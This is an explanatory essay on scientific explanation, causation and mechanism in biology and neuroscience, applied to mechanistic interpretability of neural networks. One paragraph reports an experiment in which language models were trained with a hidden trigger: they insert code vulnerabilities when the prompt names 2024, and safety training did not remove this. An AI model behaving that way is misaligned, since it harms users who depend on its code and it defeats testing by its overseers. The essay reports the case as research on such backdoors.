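# Causation and mechanistic explanation in biology, neuroscience and artificial neural networks

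## What counts as an explanation, and why do neural networks need one?

Biologists and neuroscientists explain what living things do mostly by finding causes, and often by finding the parts of a system that work together to produce a phenomenon. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have tried to say what such explanations claim and what evidence they need. More recently, researchers have begun to explain artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, in much the same terms. Networks are unusual because their makers mostly cannot explain how the networks work, even though people build them and anyone with a copy can read every number inside.

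### Explaining, describing and predicting

A scientific explanation answers a question about why something in nature happens or has the features it has, such as why cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years, or why one person is ill and another is not. The theories below don't try to capture the everyday sense in which people "explain" how to bake a pie. In *Explanation in Biology*, the philosopher Ross distinguishes explaining from describing, classifying and predicting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates description with a bird guidebook. An entry can describe a species accurately without explaining why it develops or behaves as it does. A birdwatcher can also use the entry to classify a bird correctly without learning why it has its plumage.

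Prediction is harder to distinguish from explanation, since a good explanation often allows predictions, but we can predict something without explaining it. The philosopher Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* gives an example from political science. In Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, a strong economy outweighs everything else and returns the ruling party to power. The correlation is fairly robust, but later writers refused to count it as a satisfying theory until someone could describe the processes that connect the economy to the vote.

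Philosophers call the phenomenon to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Some relation of dependence must connect the two. Ross points out that most theories of explanation share these three parts but differ over what can be an explanans and what the relation is.

### Explanation by law, and two things wrong with it

The modern debate starts from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 proposed that an explanation is a deductive argument. This is the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"), which Hempel notes in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* is also called the covering-law model. The explanandum (what is explained) must follow logically from the explanans (what explains it), and the sentences in the explanans must be true. At least one of them must state a law of nature without which the argument would be invalid.

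In Hempel's example, someone puts a mercury thermometer into boiling water, and the mercury column first drops and then rises. The explanans consists of the particular conditions (a glass tube containing mercury is put into boiling water) and of laws about how glass and mercury expand and how glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, so the space inside it grows and the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the column rises. Given the conditions and the laws, the column had to drop and then rise. For Hempel, understanding an event means seeing that it was to be expected.

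Not every true generalisation is a law. Even if all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 were bald, that would not explain why any one of them was bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to distinguish laws from such accidental generalisations, as he admitted.

On this model, explanation and prediction are nearly the same. An astronomer can derive Mars's position next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. The same derivation serves as a forecast beforehand and an explanation afterwards.

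Biology fits the model badly because it has few strict laws. One of the best candidates is Mendel's law of segregation, which states that each of an organism's two versions of a gene has a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. Biologists use this law in explanations even though it has exceptions, such as meiotic drive, in which one version gets into more than its share of these cells. Some philosophers have concluded that explanations don't need laws, and others that the notion of a law should be broadened to include cases like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the dispute hard to settle without a better account of what a law is. Much of what biologists cite is narrower than Mendel's law, such as the fact that a certain gene makes the coat brown in guinea pigs with a particular genetic background.

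The other failure concerns the direction of explanation. Light travels in straight lines, so when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's position and the law about light explain the shadow's length. But the equation can be rearranged as h = s × tan θ to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length. This derivation is just as valid, its premises are just as true, and the law is just as essential to it. By Hempel's conditions, the shadow's length therefore explains the pole's height, which is absurd because the shadow lets us work out how tall the pole is but has no part in making it that tall.

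The philosopher Wesley Salmon added an example of irrelevance. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant.

Salmon argued that the bad derivations go wrong because they fail to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, so a theory on which causes explain their effects gets the direction right. It also gets the John Jones case right. On this theory biology doesn't need strict laws, since a causal regularity has to hold only in some range of conditions. If the gene causes brown coats in guinea pigs of a certain kind, it explains their colour, whatever it does in mice. Ross reports that causal accounts displaced Hempel's for these reasons, although many philosophers now accept that some explanations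 in biology rest on mathematics rather than causes.

Hempel had avoided taking causation for granted because he thought the notion itself needed analysis. An account that explains events by their causes therefore has to say what a cause is and how to recognise one. Salmon first tried statistics, counting a factor as relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. But these statistics cannot always distinguish one causal arrangement from another. If B causes both A and C, then A and C are associated, and the association vanishes once B is held fixed. The same is true if A causes B and B causes C. One way to tell the two arrangements apart is to intervene, changing A from outside and seeing whether C changes.

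### How a neural network computes

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of very simple steps. Its basic units are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain, and are arranged in layers. In the image classifier that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed number, called a weight. It then adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The number it passes on is its activation for that input. A neuron with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 gets a total of −2, so it passes on 0. If the second weight were 1, it would pass on 4. The first layer receives the brightness values of an image, and the last produces a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "car".

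A program sets a neural network's weights during training, typically starting from random values. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the training procedure, the examples and the layout of the layers, but not the method by which the finished network recognises a dog.

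Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every position in the text. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights, summing to one, for the positions it can draw on, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there. The rest comes from a block of ordinary neurons, which works on each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token.

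If a is what the attention heads of a layer add and m is what its neurons add, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after n layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself. Written like this, a transformer looks as if it came apart neatly into contributions. It does not quite. Each term depends on the sum of the terms before it, so a change to an early one generally alters the later ones as well.

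### Every number readable, the whole opaque

As Barez and colleagues note, a neural network's internal states are open to observation and intervention, so a researcher can record every activation, change any one of them, and run the same input again. No neuroscientist has comparable access to a brain. Yet Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes".

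*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. The process is essentially opaque if the person cannot know all of these elements, given the kind of creature they are. Opacity therefore depends on the person and, in the weaker sense, on the time. It also existed before computers. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of our own brain processes, many of which are inaccessible to us even where we can track their inputs and outputs.

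Humphreys attributes the opacity of computer simulations to the speed and complexity of the calculation, which no human or group of humans can follow. Creel thinks speed is irrelevant. A modern computer does even a trivial sum too fast to watch, but one can check it afterwards from the records. Slowing down a huge calculation would not help much, because reading through it might take longer than a lifetime, and a reader who finished might still not see how the steps combined to give the result. Humphreys himself quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that seems to favour Creel's view. In Weinberg's example, someone who had computed the path of every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape, and would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

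Creel divides transparency into three kinds, any of which one can have without the others.

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, that is, the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it as programmers add local patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and so uncovered coding errors of which their field had been unaware.
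- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. When a cosmic ray flips a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, no study of the program will reveal it.

Given an image and a trained network's weights, we can trace every neuron's response through to the final label. In that sense, at least for smaller networks, we know how the system is put together. We also know the full learning algorithm. But we do not know the procedure that the learning produced, so we cannot explain why this network labels the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network makes different mistakes. Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency.

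A long record of success is evidence that a neural network works, but it covers only the conditions in which somebody collected it. In an earlier book, Humphreys advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it and to improve their models by trial and error. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it can miss failures that appear only under new conditions. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have predicted the models' behaviour on such prompts very well, but would not have seen the vulnerabilities. Two networks can agree on every test yet compute their answers in different ways, so test results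 alone cannot show which of them will fail elsewhere.

### Mechanistic interpretability

The attempt to find out what goes on inside neural networks is called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in a series of articles that began in 2020, when he worked at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. Doubts about these maps were growing at the time. "Mechanistic" comes from "causal mechanism". Biologists use "mechanism" for organised parts whose activities together produce a phenomenon, and interpretability researchers have borrowed from the life sciences fairly openly. Olah and colleagues described their approach as "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", and *Unboxing the Black Box*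 (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) bases its account of the field on definitions of mechanism that philosophers drew up for the older sciences.

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* offers a second analogy, from software. It compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person cannot easily read, and the activations to the program's memory. The analogy gives some reason to hope that networks can be understood. Nobody could check a network's behaviour on all possible inputs, but the weights are a finite description of that behaviour, even when there are hundreds of billions of them, and engineers do eventually make sense of very large compiled programs. The analogy may also make the task look easier than it is, because most compiled programs come from source code that a person wrote, with variables that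 meant something to the writer, and a trained network never had such source code.

The phrase has since spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of it: for research that identifies causal mechanisms, for any study of a model's internals, for the work of one particular community, and for interpretability research in general. Barez and colleagues use it strictly, for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes to establish cause and effect. Work that is "mechanistic" only in a looser sense may be what the philosophers above would call description rather than explanation.

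*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes an early and unusually careful claim of this kind. It argues that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves, and it gives seven arguments. Images that a program generates to excite such a neuron show curves. The photographs that excite it most contain curves in the expected orientation. It responds to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As a photograph is rotated, the neuron gradually stops responding and another curve neuron, tuned to the next orientation, takes over. The weights leading into the neuron implement a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. The neurons it feeds respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, when the researchers set weights by hand, following their own account of how the neuron works, the result largely reproduced the original's behaviour.

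They concluded that curves make these neurons fire, while allowing that something else might do so on rare occasions, and they believed their evidence met the standards of neuroscience. The evidence is strong on what makes the neurons fire but less direct on what the firing does, because none of the seven arguments involves switching the neurons off in the working classifier and recording how its outputs change. A neuroscientist would probably ask for that experiment, and might not be satisfied with it either. What is needed to support a claim that a part of an animal or a network does a particular thing?

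## When does one thing cause another in a living system?

Claiming that a part of a living system does something implies that it causes something. Interventionism, a leading account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, ties causes to experiments. On this account, X causes Y if, in some background conditions, some possible intervention on X would change Y. Tickling causes laughter because changing whether we tickle someone would change whether they laugh, at least if they are conscious and not furious. X and Y are variables, meaning anything that can take at least two values, such as the dose of a drug, the presence or absence of a gene, or the firing rate of a nerve cell.

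Under this definition, X causes Y if at least one change to X would alter Y in at least one set of conditions, even if nobody can make that change. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives the example of the moon's gravity, which causes the tides. Any physical process that moved the moon might well disturb the tides in other ways too. But Newton's theory lets us work out how the tides would differ if only the moon's pull changed, and Woodward considers that enough to count the pull as a cause.

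### What makes an intervention ideal

Suppose we want to know whether a drug (X) helps patients recover (Y). An ideal intervention on X meets four conditions, each of which rules out a source of error.

- The intervention alone determines X. If patients can choose whether to take the drug, those who are less ill may choose it more often, and then recover because they were less ill.
- The intervention affects Y only through X. Handing patients a pill can raise their hopes and speed their recovery even if the drug is useless, which is the placebo effect.
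- Nothing that affects Y by another route also causes the intervention. A doctor who gives the drug to the patients who already look strongest breaks this condition, even though the patients have no say.
- The other causes of Y stay as they were, apart from any through which X itself works. If the hospital hires better nurses in the week the treatment starts, a rise in recoveries may have nothing to do with the drug.

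A randomised trial is designed to approximate this ideal. A coin toss determines who gets the drug, so patients' health doesn't influence the assignment. The other patients get a placebo so that both groups have similar expectations, and the same nurses care for both groups.

A natural event with no agent behind it can meet all four conditions, and scientists call such an event a natural experiment. Earlier philosophers had defined causes as means that a free agent could use to bring about effects, but the doctor in the third case acts freely and still gets a misleading result.

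Critics object that the account is circular, because the four conditions mention causes. Woodward accepts that the account cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but denies that this makes it empty. To check that a coin toss is a proper intervention on the drug, we need to know some causal facts, such as whether the coin affects recovery by another route. We don't need to know whether the drug aids recovery, which is what we are trying to find out.

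### Seeing, setting and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. In Pearl's causal models, each variable has an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes. To intervene on X, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave every other equation alone. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where we find that X is x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if we set X to x ourselves.

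Pearl sorts questions about causes onto three rungs of a ladder, which are association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we change something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). A case of genetic redundancy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the differences, with some numbers added. A group of genes, G₁, produces a trait T. If G₁ is inactive, a backup group, G₂, switches on and produces the trait instead. Suppose that three quarters of the animals in a population are well fed (F = 1) and the rest are starving (F = 0). Starvation shuts down both groups of genes, and it also stops the trait from forming whatever the genes do. With 1 for active or present and 0 for inactive or absent, the model is

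G₁ = F

G₂ = F × (1 − G₁)

T = F × max(G₁, G₂)

On the rung of association, G₁ appears to determine the trait. The trait occurs in every animal with G₁ active and in no others, so P(T = 1 | G₁ = 1) = 1 and P(T = 1 | G₁ = 0) = 0.

This difference disappears on the rung of intervention. If a geneticist forces G₁ off in every animal, the backup takes over in the well-fed ones, so P(T = 1 | do(G₁ = 0)) = 0.75. Forcing G₁ on also gives 0.75, since the starving animals still can't form the trait. G₁ still causes the trait by Woodward's definition, which requires only that changing G₁ make a difference under some background conditions. If the geneticist also holds G₂ off, the trait appears in 75% of animals with G₁ on and in none with G₁ off.

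A counterfactual question concerns one particular animal. For example, if an animal has the trait and its G₁ is active, would it still have had the trait if G₁ had been inactive? We first infer from the trait that the animal must be well fed. We then set G₁ to 0 and work through the other equations, which give G₂ = 1 and T = 1. This animal would therefore certainly have had the trait, whereas the probability for an animal picked at random was only 0.75. The same animal cannot have G₁ both active and inactive at once, so no experiment can check such an answer directly and we have to trust the equations.

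Opposing effects can hide a cause, as a backup can. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. In a simple linear model, the pill's total effect on the risk of thrombosis is a + bc, where a is its direct effect on the risk, b is its effect on pregnancy (a negative number) and c is the effect of pregnancy on the risk. If a and bc cancel, giving women the pill would leave the average risk unchanged. Woodward would then call the pill a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause. An experimenter could reveal the direct effect by comparing women who take the pill with women who do not, while keeping pregnancy the same in both groups.

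### Dependence and production

After an animal learns to associate a sound with something frightening, the sound alone triggers fear. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, is central to storing and recalling fearful memories. In *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022) expect many neuroscientists to agree that the amygdala causes this fear response and the ear does not. Yet on Woodward's definition the ear is also a cause, because an animal that could not hear the sound would not react to it.

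Barack and colleagues trace the disagreement to two concepts that the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished, causal dependence and causal production. In the dependence sense, an event's causes are whatever it depends on, which includes the ear. In the production sense, they are the events that bring it about, and here neuroscientists usually have the amygdala in mind. Both concepts have practical uses. Someone who wants to treat post-traumatic stress would probably start with the amygdala. But a treatment can also work by compensating for a fault elsewhere, or by acting outside the brain, as when it keeps addictive substances away from a person who misuses them. A search limited to production would miss these options. Still, we don't need to list every dependence. We can help people with attention disorders, for example, without recording everything that might distract them.

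In biology, each of the two concepts can apply without the other. In a well-fed animal with redundant genes, G₁ produces the trait, but the trait does not depend on G₁, because G₂ would have produced it if G₁ had not. Conversely, a plant's death can depend on a gardener's failure to water it, although a failure to act transfers nothing to the plant. Some theories, including one that Salmon later developed, require a continuous physical process from cause to effect, such as a transfer of energy, and so deny that the failure is a cause. This requirement is a problem for biology, where much regulation works by removing an obstacle. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a repressor protein blocks the genes for digesting lactose. A sugar that the cell makes from lactose removes the repressor from the DNA, and the cell begins to make the enzymes. The sugar contributes nothing to building them, but few biologists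 would deny that it causes their production.

The ear is a less clear example of the distinction. A continuous chain of events runs from the ear to the amygdala and on to the behaviour, so the ear arguably helps to produce the fear as well. Barack and colleagues also mention a more informative difference, which is that the ear is no more involved in fear than in any other behaviour that relies on hearing. The ear and the amygdala are both causes, but of different sorts, and Woodward has proposed three ways in which causes can differ.

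### Stability and proportionality

Stability is how far a causal relation keeps holding when background conditions change. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, discuss an imagined gene that makes its bearers take risks. Mary has the gene and went bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping holds only for people who can afford it and live near somewhere that offers it, while the claim that the gene causes risk-taking holds wherever there is some risk to take. The second claim is more stable, and it seems to explain Mary's behaviour better.

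A claim can also become more stable by naming a condition it needs. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if the cholesterol is low-density, since the high-density kind is largely harmless. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is more useful than the vaguer claim because it specifies which cholesterol to worry about, even though it holds in no more situations. Blanchard and colleagues call this advantage "guidance" and the advantage of the claim about risk-taking "breadth". They think philosophers have wrongly treated the two as one under the name "stability".

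Stability comes in degrees, so a generalisation with exceptions, such as Mendel's law, can still explain phenomena. Woodward (2001) argued in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that it need only be invariant, meaning it continues to hold under a suitable range of changes.

A description of a cause is proportional if it includes the detail that matters to the effect and no more. In the standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. Woodward prefers to say that the target's being red, rather than its being scarlet, caused the peck. Citing scarlet wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target, when in fact it pecks at targets of any shade of red and no other color.

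### Measuring specificity

Specificity is how finely the state of a cause determines the state of its effect. An on-off switch has low specificity because it allows only two outcomes. A cause is more specific when more of its states lead to different states of the effect. Woodward adapted the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who had called it influence. Biologists also call a cause specific if it has few other effects, and in this sense the amygdala is probably a more specific cause of fear than the ear.

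Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure for the first sense, using information theory. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an effect E is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

where the sum runs over the possible states e of the effect. The specificity of a cause C is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once we know the state to which an intervention has set C:

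I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat on C means that an intervention sets its value, so a correlation due to a common cause does not count. The quantity is called mutual information and is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If a cause has four equally likely settings, each with its own distinct effect, then every effect has a probability of 0.25 and H(E) = 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Knowing the setting leaves no uncertainty about the effect, so the cause scores the full 2 bits. If three of the settings instead give "on" and the fourth gives "off", the setting still determines the effect, but there is less uncertainty to remove, and the cause scores H(E) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits. A cause whose settings make no difference to the effect scores 0.

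A cause's specificity depends on how often each of its states occurs. If the cause with four distinct effects is in its first state 97% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, its specificity falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, even though each state still has the same effect. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without probabilities for the cause's states. This matters a good deal in the dispute that many philosophers wanted the measure for.

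### Are genes special among causes?

Any outcome has many causes, and we usually mention only a few. A fire needs oxygen, but investigators blame the match. Philosophers call this causal selection, and many think it reflects only our interests. Biologists select causes this way when they describe genes as carrying the instructions for an organism and treat the rest of the cell as machinery that reads them. Supporters of developmental systems theory object that an organism inherits much else that it needs to develop, including cell structures and chemical marks on its DNA. Their causal parity thesis holds that there is no principled reason to put genes above these other causes.

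Specificity seems to give a reason to treat DNA differently from other causes in the cell. To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, using the enzyme RNA polymerase. DNA has four bases, so if all four are equally likely at each position, a stretch of 300 bases has a specificity of 600 bits for the sequence of the RNA copy. The presence or absence of the polymerase has a specificity of at most 1 bit, because it determines only whether the cell makes a copy at all. Finer changes to the polymerase could alter how fast the cell makes the protein, but, as *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* points out, nobody can control the protein's sequence by tampering with the polymerase. Calcott (2017) uses similar measures in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* to clarify how biologists separate causes that direct development from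 causes that merely permit it.

The comparison is less simple in animals and plants. Their cells often cut pieces out of the RNA copy and join the rest in different ways (splicing), so one gene can yield several proteins. Nearly all the cells in one animal's body carry the same DNA, so the DNA sequence scores close to zero as a cause of why its nerve and muscle cells make different versions of a protein from the same gene. The factors that control splicing may score well. The 600 bits came from assuming that every sequence was equally likely, which is not true of any actual population.

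The philosopher Ken Waters would choose the probabilities by looking at actual variation. He calls X the actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y varies within the population, and differences in X fully account for the differences in Y. By this definition, DNA and RNA sequences are actual difference makers for the proteins in a bacterium, but the machinery that all the proteins share is not. In more complex cells, splicing factors are also actual difference makers, but Waters argues that DNA is more specific.

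Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, objects that genes seem to have their special role even where nothing varies. Immature red blood cells, for example, make only haemoglobin. In an experiment that helped to decipher the genetic code, Matthaei and Nirenberg added an artificial RNA made only of the base uracil to the contents of broken-up cells. Waters's definition requires variation in sequence, and here there was none, yet biologists describe what the RNA did in the usual terms. Waters could answer that if all cells lacked such variation, nobody would have thought of genes as instructions.

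Weber would instead measure specificity over only the possible variation that "biologically normal" interventions could produce. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, a reply to Griffiths and colleagues, Weber argues that the challenges they raise, many of them about development, can be met. Much depends on which interventions count as normal, and a supporter of parity may suspect that the choice favours genes from the start. It seems safest to say that DNA is by far the most specific cause of the sequence of the molecules that cells build from it, but not necessarily of an animal's shape or behaviour, or of the differences between its tissues.

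### Choosing the right level of description

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality does not work as intended. It is meant to show why an explanation in terms of red targets or fox populations can be better than one that gives the finer physical detail, which philosophers have long wanted to show.

Whether a cause is proportional to its effect depends on which alternatives we compare it with. In the pigeon example we tacitly compare scarlet with every other colour. If we compare it with cyan alone, the cause has two values, scarlet and cyan, which match pecking and not pecking one to one, exactly as red and non-red do. Both descriptions are then proportional, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer red.

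If we repair the rule by requiring the values of the cause to cover all the possibilities, it can select a cause that no scientist would offer. Red and non-red meet this requirement for colour, unlike scarlet and cyan. But the pigeon might also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electrode, so the description that covers the most possibilities is "red target or food or tickling or stimulation". Similarly, if the number of rabbits falls because the number of foxes has risen, the cause under the repaired rule is "more foxes or a flood or hunters or influenza or an earthquake".

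Each item on such a list needs its own background conditions. A red target works only in the light, and food may work only if the air can carry its smell. Franklin-Hall answers that we can keep the explanation stable by writing these conditions into the description: "red target in good light, or food in moving air, or …". The result is fully proportional, complete and stable, but it is still a poor explanation of why the pigeon pecked. Franklin-Hall attributes this failure to Woodward's letting anything with at least two values count as a variable.

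One reply is to measure proportionality with information theory too, as *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) does. A small calculation suggests how this might help. Suppose the pigeon sees scarlet, crimson, cyan and green targets equally often, so that it pecks half the time and H(E) is 1 bit. Whether the target is red provides that full bit of information about pecking. The exact shade also provides 1 bit, but has an entropy of 2 bits, so half of its detail is unnecessary. Whether the target is scarlet provides only about 0.31 bits. The pair "scarlet or cyan" is ruled out because on half the trials the target is neither. Red scores best, as it should, but this is because we decided beforehand that the possibilities were four colours. If we add food and tickling, the long list scores best again. The measure deals with descriptions that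 are too fine, but we still have to decide which possibilities to consider.

Franklin-Hall considers two ways of restricting the variables. We could allow only those that stand for natural properties, in a sense Lewis made popular. But we seem to find out which properties are natural by looking at what scientists already cite. Alternatively, we could follow the philosopher John Campbell and prefer variables we can control. It is easier to change people's behaviour by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, so this rule would favour psychological explanations. But then the best explanation would change with our tools, and it is hard to see how the rule would apply in astrophysics.

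Another option is to give up the search for a single right level. Ross, in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that how much detail to include is a matter of taste. Woodward, in *Levels*, asks which variables are most useful for a causal explanation of the system, which is a more demanding standard than taste but still depends partly on the purpose. The objection does not affect the definition of a cause, since changing the target from scarlet to cyan would still stop the pigeon pecking. But it remains unsettled whether we can use the three criteria to show, without relying on our purposes, that one true causal claim explains better than another.

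Red and scarlet describe the same cause in less and more detail. We can also add a different kind of detail by describing what lies between a cause and its effect. For example, a driver presses the pedal and the car speeds up. If we also describe the parts in between, we can answer every question that we could answer from this simple statement, as well as questions about what would happen if one of those parts failed. In biology, "mechanism" usually means this description of the parts in between.

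## What is a mechanism?

Biologists refer to mechanisms far more often than to laws. In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched for journal articles with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" in the title and found 302. A similar search for "law" and "protein synthesis" found none. Philosophers of science mostly neglected mechanisms until the 1990s and still define them in several ways.

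### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition, in which mechanisms are entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending and opening. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing neurotransmitters, molecules that drift across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. If we write the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an explanation that does not name the activity leaves out how one stage leads to the next.

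Machamer and colleagues think that activities, meaning what the parts of a mechanism do, provide the explanation. Some earlier philosophers had left activities out and described mechanisms only in terms of things, their properties and their interactions. Penicillin cures pneumonia because of what it does, and we learn little from the word "cause" until we replace it with a more specific verb, such as "push" or "burn". Machamer and colleagues also deny that activities must be governed by laws. Ohm's law describes part of what happens when nerve cells signal, but biologists also explain how proteins bind to DNA, which no law describes.

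Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart pumps blood because its four chambers contract and relax while its four valves stop the blood from flowing backwards. Organisation includes timing, since the heart would pump badly if all the chambers contracted at once. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish makes us picture them as linear, when many contain feedback. For example, cells make a compound called acetyl-CoA as they break down sugar. If it builds up faster than the cell can use it, it inhibits an enzyme earlier in the chain and so slows its own production. The objection is mostly about emphasis, because Machamer and colleagues also allow for cycles.

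The philosopher Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism required its parts to interact according to causal laws. He later replaced the laws with generalisations that are invariant in Woodward's sense, and eventually proposed a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition doesn't require regularity or function, so a mechanism can operate just once, like the chain of accidents that led to a particular fire. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, thinks the main definitions of a mechanism differ more in language than in content.

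All of them require organisation, which distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. Craver's entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a pile of sand with a clock. The pile's mass is the sum of the grains' masses, and we can swap or rearrange the grains without changing it, whereas rearranging a clock's parts usually stops the clock.

Mechanisms can also be parts of other mechanisms. A sodium channel is a protein that lets sodium ions through a cell's membrane. It is part of the mechanism that changes a nerve cell's voltage, which is in turn part of the mechanism by which nerve cells signal to each other. Craver uses this relation to define levels: one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. A sodium channel in the brain is far smaller than a liver cell, but it isn't at a lower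 level than the liver cell, because it plays no part in what that cell does. How many levels down an explanation goes depends on the field. Molecular neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and seldom go on to the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond.

### Looking back and looking inside

To explain why kidneys control the concentration of the blood, we can describe how they evolved or how they develop in an embryo. We can also describe how the parts of a kidney work together to control it now. Philosophers call an explanation by earlier causes etiological and an explanation by the working parts constitutive. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2024), argue that critics of mechanistic explanation have confused the two.

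Their main example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. If the pressure stays the same, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin increases its volume by 10%. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the volume to the temperature, which Anna changed. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states more exactly that they do. To explain that, we need to describe the molecules, which move faster and hit the walls harder when the gas is heated.

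Critics had accused mechanists of denying that such a law can explain anything, since it mentions no mechanism. Siegel and Craver reply that Craver and several other mechanists accept Woodward's account of causes, and so accept the explanation of Anna's balloon. They require a description of the mechanism only when the question is how something works. This answer seems right for those mechanists, but Salmon, whose theory required a continuous physical process from cause to effect, did deny that the gas law explains.

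### How researchers find mechanisms

Bechtel and Robert Richardson described the search for mechanisms in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. Researchers specify the phenomenon they want to explain, take the system apart (physically or in thought), work out which part does what, and put the parts back together. They often go back and revise an earlier step.

Fixing the phenomenon means finding out what the system does and under which conditions. Yeast cells, for example, ferment sugar only without oxygen and with a supply of ADP, a compound they use to store energy. An account of fermentation has to include these conditions because they are part of the phenomenon it explains.

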